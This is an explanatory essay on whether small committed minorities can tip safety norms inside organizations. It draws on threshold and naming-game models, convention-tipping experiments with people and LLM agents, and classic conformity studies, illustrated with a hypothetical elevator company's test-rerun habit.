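# Can Small Committed Minorities Shift Safety Norms Inside Technical Organizations?

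## What would count as a minority shifting a safety norm?

A committed minority is a small part of a group that keeps to one position whatever the others do. Researchers in sociology, economics and physics study such minorities to explain how customs change, from the spelling of a word to the way people greet each other. The same question comes up in organizations that build dangerous technology, such as aircraft makers and AI companies, when engineers conclude that their employer checks too little before it goes ahead. These engineers are usually few, and most have no management authority. The organization may change in response, or it may only issue a statement and carry on as before, and it can take outsiders years to tell which has happened.

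### Norms, conventions and tipping points

A safety norm is a shared expectation in an organization about what people must check, report or stop before work goes ahead. Suppose a company makes control software for elevators. Its manual requires each release to pass an automatic test that simulates a power cut with a full car and checks whether the brake holds. When the test fails, though, the engineers run it again and ship if it passes the second time. New hires pick this up within a month. The norm at this company is therefore to rerun a failed test, regardless of what the manual requires.

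Blocking a release after any test failure catches far more faults than letting engineers ship if the test passes on a second run. Suppose a software fault makes the brake slip in one run out of twenty. If a single failure blocks the release, the test catches the fault one time in twenty, which is already poor. If engineers can ship after a second-run pass, the fault has to show up twice in a row to be caught, which happens one time in 400.

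The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society*, distinguishes social norms from written rules for a similar reason. On her account, a norm exists when enough people believe it exists and expect enough others to follow it, and each person's willingness to comply depends on that expectation. She describes a culture in which the law forbids bribing officials and many people privately condemn it, yet bribery is widespread. An engineer may likewise think the rerun is a disgrace and still do it, because everyone else does and because whoever holds up the release has to explain the delay.

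A convention is a norm people follow because others do, and any option would work if everyone chose it. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (Ye and Zino, 2024) gives the example of walking on the left or the right of a crowded sidewalk. The paper uses "norm" and "convention" interchangeably, which is reasonable for building models, but the distinction matters for safety. Nobody gains by walking on the left when everyone else walks on the right, but an engineer who ships past a failed test meets a deadline even if all the others hold their releases. Similarly, Zohar (2016), in slides on workplace safety, describes crews that fall behind schedule when they pause for preventive maintenance or wait for a pressure relief valve to reach the required level. Since an injury is unlikely on any given day, skipping these steps looks rational each time.

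Bicchieri argues that an established norm turns this kind of conflict into something closer to a convention. People prefer to comply as long as they expect enough others to comply, and they go back to acting in their own interest when they lose that expectation. Models of convention change may therefore still apply to safety norms, but they leave out deadline pressure, which continues after the norm has changed.

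Those models are used to find a tipping point, or critical mass, which is the share of committed members above which the rest of the group switches to their position. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) reports that experiments and simulations typically put it at 20–30% of the population, while *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) points to studies in which far smaller minorities were enough. The idea fits a pattern that Ye and Zino find in real customs, which tend to persist for a long time and then disappear quickly. China's Manchu government began trying to abolish footbinding in 1665, but the practice was still nearly universal among women in northern rural counties at the start of the twentieth century. It then disappeared within about thirty years.

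### How a few people can get their way

A small group can prevail in a company in three ways, and only one of them, tipping, depends on the group's share of the workforce.

In the tipping route, the minority persuades colleagues or coordinates with them. Persuasion changes what colleagues think about the brake test, while coordination changes only what they expect of each other. At the elevator company, half the engineers may already dislike the rerun, each believing that the rest are happy with it. If nine of them announce that they will hold any release with a failed test, and then visibly do so, the others learn that people at the company do hold releases.

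Bargaining works without changing any colleague's mind. The group threatens to leave or to go public, and management gives way because it expects to lose more by resisting. Three people may be enough if nobody else understands the brake code. *The Consequences of Social Movements* (Bosi, Giugni and Uba, 2016) describes research by Joseph Luders that explains concessions to protest movements in a similar way, by comparing what the target expects to lose by conceding with what it expects to lose by resisting. For campaigns against companies, it cites Brayden King, who identifies two sources of leverage: damage to the firm's reputation, and the impression that its conduct is financially risky. An insider who has seen the test results should be well placed to use both. But management may reverse the concession once the threat is gone.

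Going public also overlaps with whistleblowing. A whistleblower is a current or former member who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organization. They may be bargaining or may have given up on bargaining.

The remaining route is stop authority, the formal power of a person or office to halt a launch, release or operation, where a minority of one can be enough. Under US offshore drilling rules (eCFR), an operator must give all personnel the authority to stop work when they see an imminent risk of death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Anyone who receives the order to stop must obey immediately. Work can resume only when one designated individual on the facility determines that the danger does not exist or has passed, and the operator must document that decision in writing as soon as practicable. An ordinary worker can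 therefore force a pause and a written decision. The rules also require that workers can use this power "without fear of reprisal", but even stop authority depends on the norm among colleagues, because no regulation can make a crew welcome a halt that puts everyone behind schedule.

People can gain formal power by rising into positions that carry it. Bosi and colleagues review work on "institutional activists", who pursue a movement's aims through ordinary bureaucratic channels. They cite Lee Ann Banaszak's finding that feminists working this way in the United States, from the Kennedy to the Clinton administration, produced concrete policy changes. But the evidence is mixed, as they also cite a comparative study by Htun and Weldon, which found that autonomous women's movements, rather than lobbying from inside, brought about laws against violence against women. Authorities can also absorb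 activists who cooperate closely with them.

Most campaigns mix these routes. The sociologist Kenneth Andrews, whose work Bosi and colleagues also discuss, argues that movements have to mix them. In his view, a group that can only persuade or only disrupt is in a weak position.

### Voice and exit

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, supplied the usual terms for the choice between staying in an organization and leaving it. As Hirschman later put it in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, discontented members can stay and complain in the hope of improving matters (voice), or they can go elsewhere (exit).

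The chance to leave can strengthen voice, because managers listen more closely to an engineer who has another offer and whose departure would hurt. It can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. Hirschman saw this with the Nigerian railways, where competition from trucks did not improve the poor service because the customers who would have complained the most had moved their freight to the road.

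A safety minority's threat to resign has the most influence before anyone carries it out. Once the nine engineers have left, the next release meeting is a little easier for those who want to ship. The engineers may do more good elsewhere, and some people leave to start their own company, as the founders of Anthropic did when they left OpenAI, but that is different from changing the organization they left.

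Some theorists have since concluded that power comes only from being able to leave easily. Schoppa objects in *Taking Voice Seriously* that they overlook how difficulty leaving can itself push people into collective action and voice. The objection has some merit, because managers can learn from a complaint which test failed and what to do about it, while a resignation shows them only that someone was unhappy. If Schoppa is right, engineers with few outside offers still have some power, provided that enough of them are in the same position and know it.

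### Five levels of change

Even if the campaign seems to work, it matters what has changed. Zohar and Luria (2005) study safety climate, which is employees' shared sense of how much safety counts at their workplace. They treat the practices people enact, as distinct from those the organization formally declares, as the best indicator of its true priorities. Zohar (2014) adds that employees judge the priority of safety by how it fares against competing demands such as speed and cost. Employees therefore learn little about that priority from a safety rule that has never made anyone miss a deadline.

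It helps to sort results into five levels.

| Level | What changes | At the elevator company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public words | What leaders say about safety | The chief executive tells customers that a failed brake test always stops a release |
| Written rules | What manuals, policies and contracts require | The manual forbids a rerun until someone has found the cause of the failure |
| Resources | Money, staff and time for safety work | The test team gets a second rig and two more engineers |
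| Practice under pressure | What people do when safety costs a deadline or a sale | A delivery to the largest customer waits because the test failed |
| Persistence | Whether the practice lasts for years | Releases still wait five years later, under new managers |

Suppose the nine engineers campaign for a year. The chief executive makes the announcement, and the company revises the manual. The test team gets its rig but only one new engineer. In October, the test fails on the Friday before a delivery with a late penalty. The new manual lets a vice president waive the rule, a provision nobody contested in the spring, and the vice president signs the waiver within the hour. By the following summer, the company has a form for such waivers. The campaign has won the public statement, the written rule and most of the resources it asked for, but the norm is roughly what it was before.

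A committed minority may find it easier to change what a company says about safety than what it does. Bosi and colleagues report that movements have more effect on which issues reach the agenda than on whether anyone adopts and implements a policy. That finding comes mainly from studies of governments and may not fully apply to companies, but the incentive is similar because a company loses less by publishing a statement than by delivering late. A published rule is still useful because the next dissenter can cite it.

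Change can also skip levels, as when one team stops rerunning the test and other teams copy it while the manual stays the same. It is harder to judge a company where releases wait only because the nine insist on it every time. Practice has changed there without a change in the shared expectation. The way to tell is to check whether releases still wait during a week when all nine are away.

A minority has shifted a safety norm when people outside the minority expect a failed test to stop the release, act on that expectation even when doing so has drawbacks for them, and keep doing so after the campaigners have gone. This is a demanding standard. Changes at the other levels are also results, but of a different kind, and a company's promise is weak evidence about what its managers will do when a test fails.

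### Would it have happened anyway?

Even a lasting change in practice may have nothing to do with the minority. Suppose the elevator company starts holding its releases in the same year that a rival's elevator drops four floors and a regulator asks every manufacturer for its brake-test records. The nine engineers will remember their campaign as the cause, though the vice president may attribute the change to the regulator's letter.

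In *Policy Outcomes*, a study of climate campaigns, Nulman (2015) addresses the same problem by asking what would have happened to the policies without the campaigns. Nobody can observe that directly, but some evidence bears on it. Timing can rule out causes. If the company changed its practice before the rival's accident, the accident did not cause the change. The content of the new rule can be more informative. If it contains the engineers' own wording, or goes further than the regulator asked, their work probably shaped it. Comparison with other companies is better still, where possible. The other manufacturers got the same letter, so if those with no internal campaign adopted the same rule that year, the campaign probably added little.

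Often several causes will have mattered together. For example, an accident makes managers want a new rule within days, and a minority of engineers has already spent two years drafting one. Nothing would have changed without the accident, but the company might have adopted a weaker rule without the engineers, so they deserve some of the credit, though not all of it.

The choice of cases can also mislead. Bosi and colleagues observe that most research on the outcomes of movements looks at successful ones. The sociologist William Gamson avoided this problem by drawing a random sample of 53 American protest groups, but they write that later scholars of movement outcomes almost completely ignored his approach. It is hard to see how anyone could draw a random sample of safety disputes inside companies. The well-known cases drew attention because there was an accident or because someone spoke out.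 Disputes leave little trace when an engineer quietly wins the argument and so prevents an accident, or when an engineer loses and turns out to be wrong about the danger.

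## How small can a group be and still tip the rest, according to the models?

In the models, the smallest group that can tip the rest ranges from one person in several hundred to well over half the population. The range is wide largely because each model assumes a different rule for how people influence one another. Whether nine engineers could end the habit of rerunning failed brake tests depends on which rule is closest to how their colleagues behave.

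### Thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed one of the simplest rules, in which each person acts once a certain number or proportion of others have acted. This threshold is the point where the benefits of joining in start to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. His main example is a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but he also mentions strikes, because being one of only a few strikers is risky. It is similarly risky to be one of only a few engineers who hold a release.

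Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 acts alone, which prompts the person with threshold 1 to join, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still acts, but nobody is willing to be second, so the cascade ends with one participant. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, even though 99 of the 100 people are the same.

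In general, let *F(x)* be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and *r(t)* the share acting at time *t*. Then *r(t+1) = F[r(t)]*, and the process stops where *F(r) = r*. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, state that a full cascade requires more than *L* people to have a threshold of *L* or lower, for every number *L* from zero to one less than the size of the group. The altered crowd fails this condition at *L* = 1, since only one person has a threshold of 1 or lower.

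The committed minority in this model is the people with threshold 0, and it doesn't have to reach a fixed share of the group. Two committed people would be enough in the altered crowd, because the second would fill the gap. But if everyone else had a threshold of 10, nine committed engineers would bring in no one, and ten would bring in the whole company.

Knowing the average threshold doesn't help much in predicting how many people will act. Granovetter modeled 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve around 25. About six end up acting if the standard deviation is a little below 12.2, but nearly all do if it is a little above. Chance matters too. When he considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, more than half ended with one participant or none. Two divisions of the same company could therefore respond very differently to the same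 campaign even if their cultures were the same.

Some of this fragility comes from assuming that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko let the chance of acting rise smoothly as participation approaches a person's threshold, and they let people drop out again. This small amount of randomness removed most of the unpredictability, because someone occasionally acts early and fills a gap that would have stopped the spread. The other assumption, that people can see how many others are acting, is harder to relax, because an engineer who privately disapproves of reruns but signs off on them doesn't prompt anyone else to act.

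### The 10% result

In the naming game, people influence each other by talking in pairs. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) uses a version with two opinions, which here are A (hold the release) and B (rerun the test). A person can hold A, B or both. At each step, a random speaker voices one of their opinions to a random listener. If the listener already holds that opinion, both people keep only that one. If not, the listener adds it and now holds both.

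Converting someone who reruns tests therefore takes two conversations. The first leaves them with both opinions, and the second removes the old one if nobody has argued for reruns in between. Committed members speak and listen like everyone else but never change their opinion.

Let *p* be the committed share, all of it holding A. Let $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_{AB}$ be the shares of uncommitted people who hold A, B or both. In a very large population where anyone can talk to anyone, these shares change as follows:

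$$\frac{dn_A}{dt} = -n_A n_B + n_{AB}^2 + n_{AB}\,n_A + \tfrac{3}{2}\,p\,n_{AB}$$

$$\frac{dn_B}{dt} = -n_A n_B + n_{AB}^2 + n_{AB}\,n_B - p\,n_B$$

The last term in each line is the effect of the committed group, which draws people out of B and helps those with both opinions settle on A. The remaining terms are symmetric in A and B and favor whichever opinion is already more common.

When *p* is small, most people who have just heard the case for holding a release next talk to someone who reruns tests, and they drop the new idea. The population settles at a balance point where the majority wins people back as fast as the committed group draws them away. There is a second balance point, with fewer people on the old opinion, but it is unstable. If chance carries the population past it, everyone else converts. As *p* grows, the two points move toward each other, and at *p* = 0.0979 they merge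 and vanish. Above that share, the only balance point left is the one where everybody holds A.

Just below the tipping point, about 65% of the population still holds only the old opinion, so a count of converts would show a solid majority against the change until the tipping point is reached.

The time to full agreement also changes abruptly at this point. Below it, the time grows exponentially with the size of the population, so doubling the population roughly squares the time. Above it, the time grows only with the logarithm of the size, so going from 1,000 people to a million only doubles it. In Rensselaer's announcement, *Minority Rules* (2011), co-author Boleslaw Szymanski said that a group below 10% would need a time "comparable to the age of the universe". That is a fair description of a large society, but it overstates the wait in a team of 30, where a lucky run of conversations can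 let a group slightly below the threshold win over the rest.

The 10% figure depends most on the assumptions that committed members never waver and that changing one's mind has little downside. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a primer on these models, puts the threshold between 10% and 40% when people differ in how strongly they are committed. Xie and colleagues describe their model as suited to situations where the second assumption holds. Holding a release before a deadline has serious downsides, so 10% is probably too low for a safety norm that requires it.

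### An organization of 1,000

If 60 people in an organization of 1,000 are committed to holding releases and everyone else starts out rerunning tests, the equations give a stable balance of about 858 people who only rerun, 68 who hold both opinions and 14 converts. For everyone else to convert, chance would first have to bring the 858 down to somewhere near 474. The tipping point is at about 98 committed members. With 120, there is no stable balance short of full conversion, and all 880 others convert. Growing the group from 20 to 60 would therefore achieve very little unless it kept growing past the tipping point.

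This assumes that nobody on the other side is equally stubborn. A few senior engineers may believe the test is faulty and holding releases wastes money. Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of opinions on social networks*, add an opposing committed group to the equations. The table shows where 1,000 people end up in their version, counting the committed members.

| Committed to holding | Committed to rerunning | Only hold | Hold both opinions | Only rerun |
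| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 0 | 74 | 68 | 858 |
| 120 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 | 50 | 900 | 44 | 56 |
| 120 | 100 | 195 | 131 | 674 |

Fifty committed opponents raise the tipping point from 98 to about 111, so a group of 120 still wins, although it can no longer convert everyone. A hundred opponents raise it to about 129, so the same group is too small.

The lead that the minority needs over its opponents shrinks as the opposition grows, from 61 people when there are 50 opponents to 29 when there are 100. It reaches zero when each side has 16.23% of the population. If either group is larger than that, there is no tipping point, and each new recruit brings a small, steady gain. A campaign in a deeply divided organization should therefore expect slow progress rather than a sudden switch.

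These figures are for a population where everyone can talk to everyone. Xie and colleagues also simulated a random network of 200 people with about six contacts each. With 10% committed to each side, the new opinion had still not taken over after 2,500 time steps. With 12.5% committed to the new opinion and 10% to the old one, the new opinion took over within 250 steps.

The naming game has a tipping point because it gives the majority an extra advantage. In the voter model, a person copies a random contact, so each opinion gains followers only in proportion to its current share. Xie and colleagues note that this model has no abrupt transition. They cite a result by Mobilia and colleagues under which, with committed groups of 120 and 100, the larger group's opinion would fluctuate around a 55% share of the population. In the naming game, the same two groups leave the larger group's opinion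 with about a fifth. *Breaking coexistence* (2025) likewise finds that when the two committed groups differ in size, there is no critical number of committed members in the "partisan" voter model, where people lean toward a preferred opinion.

*Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015) finds that the more opinions the uncommitted people are split among, the smaller the committed group needed to win them over. A company where each team handles failed tests differently should therefore be easier to unite around one rule than a company where everyone reruns them.

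Once the switch has happened, the 120 could in principle relax their commitment. *Tipping to Climate Action* (2025) uses a related model in which people remember past interactions, and there the change is irreversible. Even if the committed group later shrinks, nobody is left to argue for the old opinion. This assumes that people can only get the old opinion from someone who already holds it. That isn't true of reruns, because an engineer who has never seen one can still think of it just before a delivery.

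### Meetings, reluctance and position

Much persuasion at work happens in meetings. Iacopini and colleagues extend the naming game to groups, in which one person speaks and all the others listen. Under their stricter rule, the group can agree on the speaker's option only if every listener already knows it. Even then, they agree and drop the alternative only with probability β. Otherwise, listeners who didn't know the option add it to what they already hold. A low β means people are reluctant to drop either option.

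The researchers ran this model on contact data collected with wearable sensors from 327 people at a French high school. A single committed person converted all the others in about 95% of the simulations when β was 0.336, but failed to do so when β was 1.

Reluctance to change can help the side that wants change, because every time a group agrees on the old option, its members forget the new one. If such agreements are rare, people keep the new option in mind while the committed person repeats it. But too much or too little reluctance prevents the minority from taking over. With 3% of the population committed, both options stayed in use indefinitely at a β of 0.28, the minority took over at 0.41, and the majority held at high values.

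This result assumes that everyone adds the new option the first time they hear it and hesitates only about dropping an option. A manager who won't even consider holding a release is more like one of the committed opponents in the table. The single person in 327 wins among colleagues who are willing to keep both practices in mind, which may describe a research group better than a production line.

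Under the same rule, the minority wins over a narrower range of β as meetings grow from two people to five, because a single listener who hasn't heard of the new option can block agreement. In much larger meetings the range widens again, because each successful agreement converts many people at once.

The tipping point also depends on who the committed members are. In *A unified framework for identifying influential nodes in hypergraphs*, Hao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested ways of choosing them in the group version of the naming game on three real networks. Choosing well-connected people instead of random ones lowered the tipping point substantially. One of the best measures adds up *1 − 1/size* over all the groups a person belongs to. A meeting of three counts for 0.67 and an all-hands meeting of 500 for 0.998, so an engineer who sits in eight small meetings scores far higher than one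 who attends only the all-hands.

In Granovetter's model, personal ties can have a similar effect. Someone with a threshold of 50% stays out when 48 of 100 people are acting. But if 20 of the 100 are friends, 15 of those friends are acting, and each friend counts double, the person perceives a share of 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins.

A committed minority can also be smaller if its members move around. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* simulates people on a grid or network who do whatever most of their neighbors have recently been doing. Committed members who stay in place need to make up roughly 25% of the population, the same share that Damon Centola and colleagues found in laboratory experiments. If they occasionally swap places with a neighbor, the required share falls by about a factor of ten. The longer people remember past behavior,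 the larger the committed group has to be, though each additional step of memory adds less. The minority won in most configurations given enough time, so a low threshold in this model partly reflects the long time allowed. The model also leaves out punishment, values and rank, any of which could matter more in a company than who a person's neighbors are.

### When one option has an advantage

The basic naming game assumes that its two options are equally attractive. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Indirect tipping* by replacing the simulated people with language-model agents, which have their own biases. Pairs of agents try to choose the same word, and each agent sees a record of its recent interactions. The researchers then used a mathematical model of these agents to calculate tipping thresholds for large populations.

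For one pair of words in a population of DeepSeek agents, a committed group of 3% could replace the established word with the other, but the reverse change took more than 63%. For some pairs, the switch happened without any committed agents, and no committed group of any size could reverse it. Smaller populations could have different thresholds, and results for the same pair varied between language models.

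Agents choosing words differ greatly from engineers facing a late penalty, so the percentages don't carry over. But the asymmetry makes it hard to speak of a single tipping point for an organization. If shipping on time is more attractive, a small group might be able to bring back the rerun after a large group had ended it.

Flint and colleagues also found that a committed group too small to replace one word with another directly could sometimes do it in two steps, by first moving the population to a third word. Fewer than 10% of the possible two-step routes required committed shares that added up to less than the share needed for the direct switch. At the elevator company, the first step might be asking engineers to explain each rerun in writing, and the second asking them to stop. Flint and colleagues mention, in connection with a study of people, the risk that the intermediate practice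 becomes entrenched. In that case, the engineers would keep rerunning and writing explanations.

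## What have experiments on minority influence found?

When people gained only by matching one another, a committed minority of about a quarter of the group was enough to replace an established convention. When the first people to switch lost money, groups often kept a convention that nearly all their members wanted to drop. Minorities that tried to change people's beliefs changed few publicly stated views, although they seem to have had more influence on private ones.

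### Naming a face

For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people over the web and assigned them to ten online groups. Everyone in a group saw the same picture of a face. In each round, people played in new random pairs, and both partners typed a name for the face at the same time. If the names matched, each partner earned 10 cents. If not, each lost 10 cents, though nobody's total could fall below zero. Each then saw what the other had typed. Players didn't know who they were playing with or how many people were trying to coordinate.

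Nobody earned anything for group-wide agreement, but every group soon settled on one name. Once no more than two participants were using other names, the researchers' confederates all began typing a different name, such as "Mary", and kept typing it until the game ended.

The groups had between 20 and 30 members. These sizes must include the confederates, because 194 recruits in ten groups is only about 19 per group. Sloane's press release for the university, *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, simplifies this to ten groups of 20.

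In five groups, confederates made up less than 25% of the members. Centola mentions shares of 17%, 19% and 21% in Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*. All five groups kept the old name, and on average only 6% of the other members were using the new one by the final round. In the other five groups, confederates made up 25–31% of the members, and the new name won a majority every time. At 25–27%, between 72% and 100% of the other members adopted it, and at 31% all of them did. In one matched pair of groups, the new name won a majority only in the group with one extra confederate.

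Ten groups is a small sample, but the five with the largest minorities were also the five with the most converts. If the size of the minority had no effect, that would happen only about once in 252 experiments. The exact tipping point is less certain. In a group of 24, five confederates make up 21% and six make up 25%, so testing groups of this size can't show where between those percentages it lies.

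### Memory and pay

The researchers had predicted a threshold near 25% from a model in which people remember only their recent interactions. In the naming game behind the 10% result, a person picks at random among the names they currently hold. In the researchers' model, a person uses whichever name they heard most often in their last *M* interactions as a listener. Data from earlier experiments on the same website suggested an *M* of about 12, and with that value the rule correctly predicted about 80% of participants' choices.

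It is possible to work out the threshold from this rule. Let *C* be the committed share and *q* the share of everyone else using the new name. The chance *h* of hearing the new name in any one interaction is then *C + (1 − C)q*. If *X* is the number of times a person heard it in the last 12 interactions, and ties are broken at random, a very large group is in balance when

$$q = P(X > 6) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(X = 6), \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}(12,\,h)$$

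When 20% of the group is committed to the new name, the group settles into a state where fewer than 2% of the others use it at any moment. With 24% committed, about 7% of the others do. Above 24.2%, the group can settle only when everybody uses the new name.

In Centola and colleagues' simulations, the committed share needed to change a group's norm rose from a little over 10% when people remembered four interactions to about 40% when they remembered 100. By this measure, the nine engineers at the elevator company could tip a workforce of 37 if their colleagues judged what was normal from the last dozen releases, but a workforce of only about 22 if their colleagues went by the last hundred.

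In an extension of the model, the threshold also depends on pay, because people multiply how often they have heard a name by what a match on it pays. Sloane writes that a minority could still win after the researchers doubled and tripled the payment for sticking with the old name. That result comes from the extended model, and participants in the experiment never faced such payments. With a memory of 12, the model's threshold is about 43% when the old name pays twice as much and slightly over half when it pays three times as much, so Centola and colleagues seem too optimistic when they call the increase marginal. If the new name pays twice as much, less than 10% is enough.

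The 25% figure therefore applies when both options are equally good and people judge by their last dozen or so encounters. The researchers say they don't expect it to be universal. An engineer who gains from shipping on time is more like a participant who would be paid more for using the old name.

### The same game with language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language-model agents play a game like the one in Flint and colleagues' study, but the agents chose between two letters instead of two words. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The researchers started each population in full agreement on one letter, then added agents that always chose the other.

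A letter is "strong" if populations starting with no history tended to settle on it. The table shows how many committed agents it took to replace each letter.

| Model | Population | To replace the weak letter | To replace the strong letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

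The zero means the population abandoned the weak letter without any committed agents. The rows aren't perfectly comparable, since the Llama 3 agents remembered three rounds and the others remembered five. All four models are also now several generations old.

Agents with no history chose the two letters about equally often, so their first choices didn't show which one would be harder to dislodge. The bias appeared only once they had a history. A Llama 3.1 agent that had failed to match twice, playing M and then Q, chose M next 85% of the time. After failing with Q and then M, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this built up over many rounds until one letter dominated.

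Ashery and colleagues don't treat the agents as stand-ins for people, and their results don't establish what percentage of a human workplace would have to be committed to change a norm. But the results do show that asking individuals which of two practices they prefer may not reveal which one the group will defend. If half the engineers in a survey favored holding releases, that would be weak evidence that the rerun was easy to remove.

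### Changing minds

Players in these naming games have no reason to care whether the person pictured is really named Mary. Safety disputes also involve beliefs, such as whether the brake is likely to slip. Older research in social psychology examined whether a minority can change what people think they see.

In *Influence of a Consistent Minority on the Responses of a Majority*, Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969) put two confederates in each group of six and showed the group 36 blue slides of differing shades. In some groups, the confederates called every slide green, and in others they called 24 green and 12 blue. According to a teaching summary, *Moscovici et al. (1969)*, the other participants answered green 8.42% of the time when the confederates were consistent and 1.25% when they weren't.

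That is about three slides out of 36 in the first case and less than one in the second. The minority lost most of its effect when it said green only two-thirds of the time. An engineer who calls a rerun unacceptable in March and approves one in April may lose influence in the same way.

The confederates made up a third of each group, well above the tipping point in the face-naming experiment, but the majority hardly changed their answers. This is probably because they had less to gain by switching. In the face-naming game, anyone who kept using the old name lost money whenever they met a confederate. In the color experiment, people lost nothing by disagreeing with the two confederates, and they could see that the slides were blue.

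Some of the influence may not have shown up in what people said aloud. In a color discrimination test, participants who had heard a consistent minority drew the line between blue and green differently. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) tested whether a minority could change what people see by asking participants which color they saw on a white screen after the slide was gone. Blue and green slides leave afterimages of different colors, and most people don't know which color to expect, so the afterimage is hard to fake. The reported color shifted when the confederate represented a minority, and it shifted more after the confederate had left. Later attempts to replicate this result were mixed, so the study is weak evidence of such a change.

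The broader claim that minorities have more influence in private than in public has better support. Wendy Wood and colleagues' meta-analysis of 97 studies, *Minority Influence* (1994), found that minorities had the most effect on people's private answers to questions only indirectly related to the minority's position. They had less effect on people's private views about the issue itself and on what people were willing to say publicly. Wood and colleagues attribute the difference partly to people's reluctance to be seen siding with a deviant group. They also found that consistent minorities had more influence.

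At the elevator company, colleagues might reject the campaign against reruns and still become stricter about the door sensors. The nine engineers probably wouldn't get credit for the change and might not notice it. But a safety norm requires someone to hold the release in front of other people, so a private change of mind isn't enough.

### The second dissenter

It takes much less support to keep a dissenter from giving in than to convert a majority. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes experiments in which groups of seven to nine college students said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one student in each group were confederates of the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 trials the confederates all gave the same wrong answer. People judging alone made errors less than 1% of the time. The 123 students who faced a unanimous majority went along with its wrong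 answer in 36.8% of their choices, although about a quarter of them never did.

Students made errors 3.6% of the time against a single opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and adding more opponents made little further difference. Unanimity mattered much more. When one other person gave correct answers, the students made only a quarter as many errors. Their errors also dropped, to 9%, when the dissenter chose a line that was further off than the majority's.

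Asch also tested what happened when students lost their ally. For six trials, a partner gave correct answers, and 18 of 27 students resisted the majority completely. When the partner then began agreeing with the majority, the students gave in about as often as those who had never had support. In another version, the partner left for an appointment with the dean. Errors rose less sharply than when the partner switched sides, so the partner's support still had some effect after they left.

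In Asch's experiment, dissent suffered less when a student's partner left than when the partner joined the majority. A manager who wants to break up a group of dissenters may therefore achieve more by persuading one to change sides than by getting one to leave. The finding also qualifies the worry that exit weakens voice. However, the students faced only a few more trials after their partner left, while an engineer whose ally has resigned may have to go on objecting for years. The students were also plainly right about the lines, while an engineer who thinks the brake will slip may be wrong.

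Organizations sometimes try to get the benefits of dissent by assigning someone to argue against a plan. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared these devil's advocates with people who sincerely disagreed with their group. The sincere dissenters stimulated more original thinking in the rest of the group, even when the group knew that the devil's advocate personally believed the assigned position. If the result carries over, an elevator company that appoints someone to oppose each release will benefit less than it would from listening to the engineers who already object. The study measured the quality of people's thinking, and doesn't show that sincere dissenters are more likely to get their way.

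### When the first to switch loses money

A norm can survive even when everyone privately wants to abandon it. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) tested this with 1,020 students in 54 groups, most of them with 20 members. In each round, randomly paired students chose between blue and green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and it quickly became the norm. After that, each student had some chance each round of coming to prefer green, until eventually everyone would have been better off if the whole group had switched to green.

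When two people chose different colors, both incurred a penalty, and it was larger for the one whose color was less common in the group. Whoever switched first therefore faced the largest penalty. The researchers planted no committed minority, so any campaign for green had to come from the participants.

Their model builds on Granovetter's thresholds but derives each one from the person's incentives:

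$$f_i = 0.5 - 0.5\,(1+\gamma_i)\,\frac{b}{p}$$

Here, $f_i$ is the share of others who must have switched before person *i* switches, *b* is the gain from choosing the preferred color, *p* is the maximum penalty, and $\gamma_i$ is the number of rounds by which person *i* believes their own switch will speed up the change. The researchers define the group's tipping threshold as the value of $f_i$ for someone who expects to make no difference ($\gamma_i = 0$).

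When the gain is 14% of the maximum penalty, the tipping threshold is 43%, and a person would go first only if they believed that doing so would bring the change forward by more than six rounds. When the gain is 40% of the maximum penalty, the threshold is 30%, and believing that the change would come one and a half rounds sooner is enough. Participants' beliefs averaged an estimated 1.73 rounds, with a standard deviation of 1.91. About one person in a hundred would therefore be willing to go first at the 43% threshold, compared with more than half at the 30% threshold.

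The model predicted that groups would change if the threshold was below about 35%, but not if it was higher. Six groups played under each condition.

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger gain from changing | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Faster feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |
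| Groups of ten | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for the earliest switchers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Public information about what most people prefer | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| A poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |

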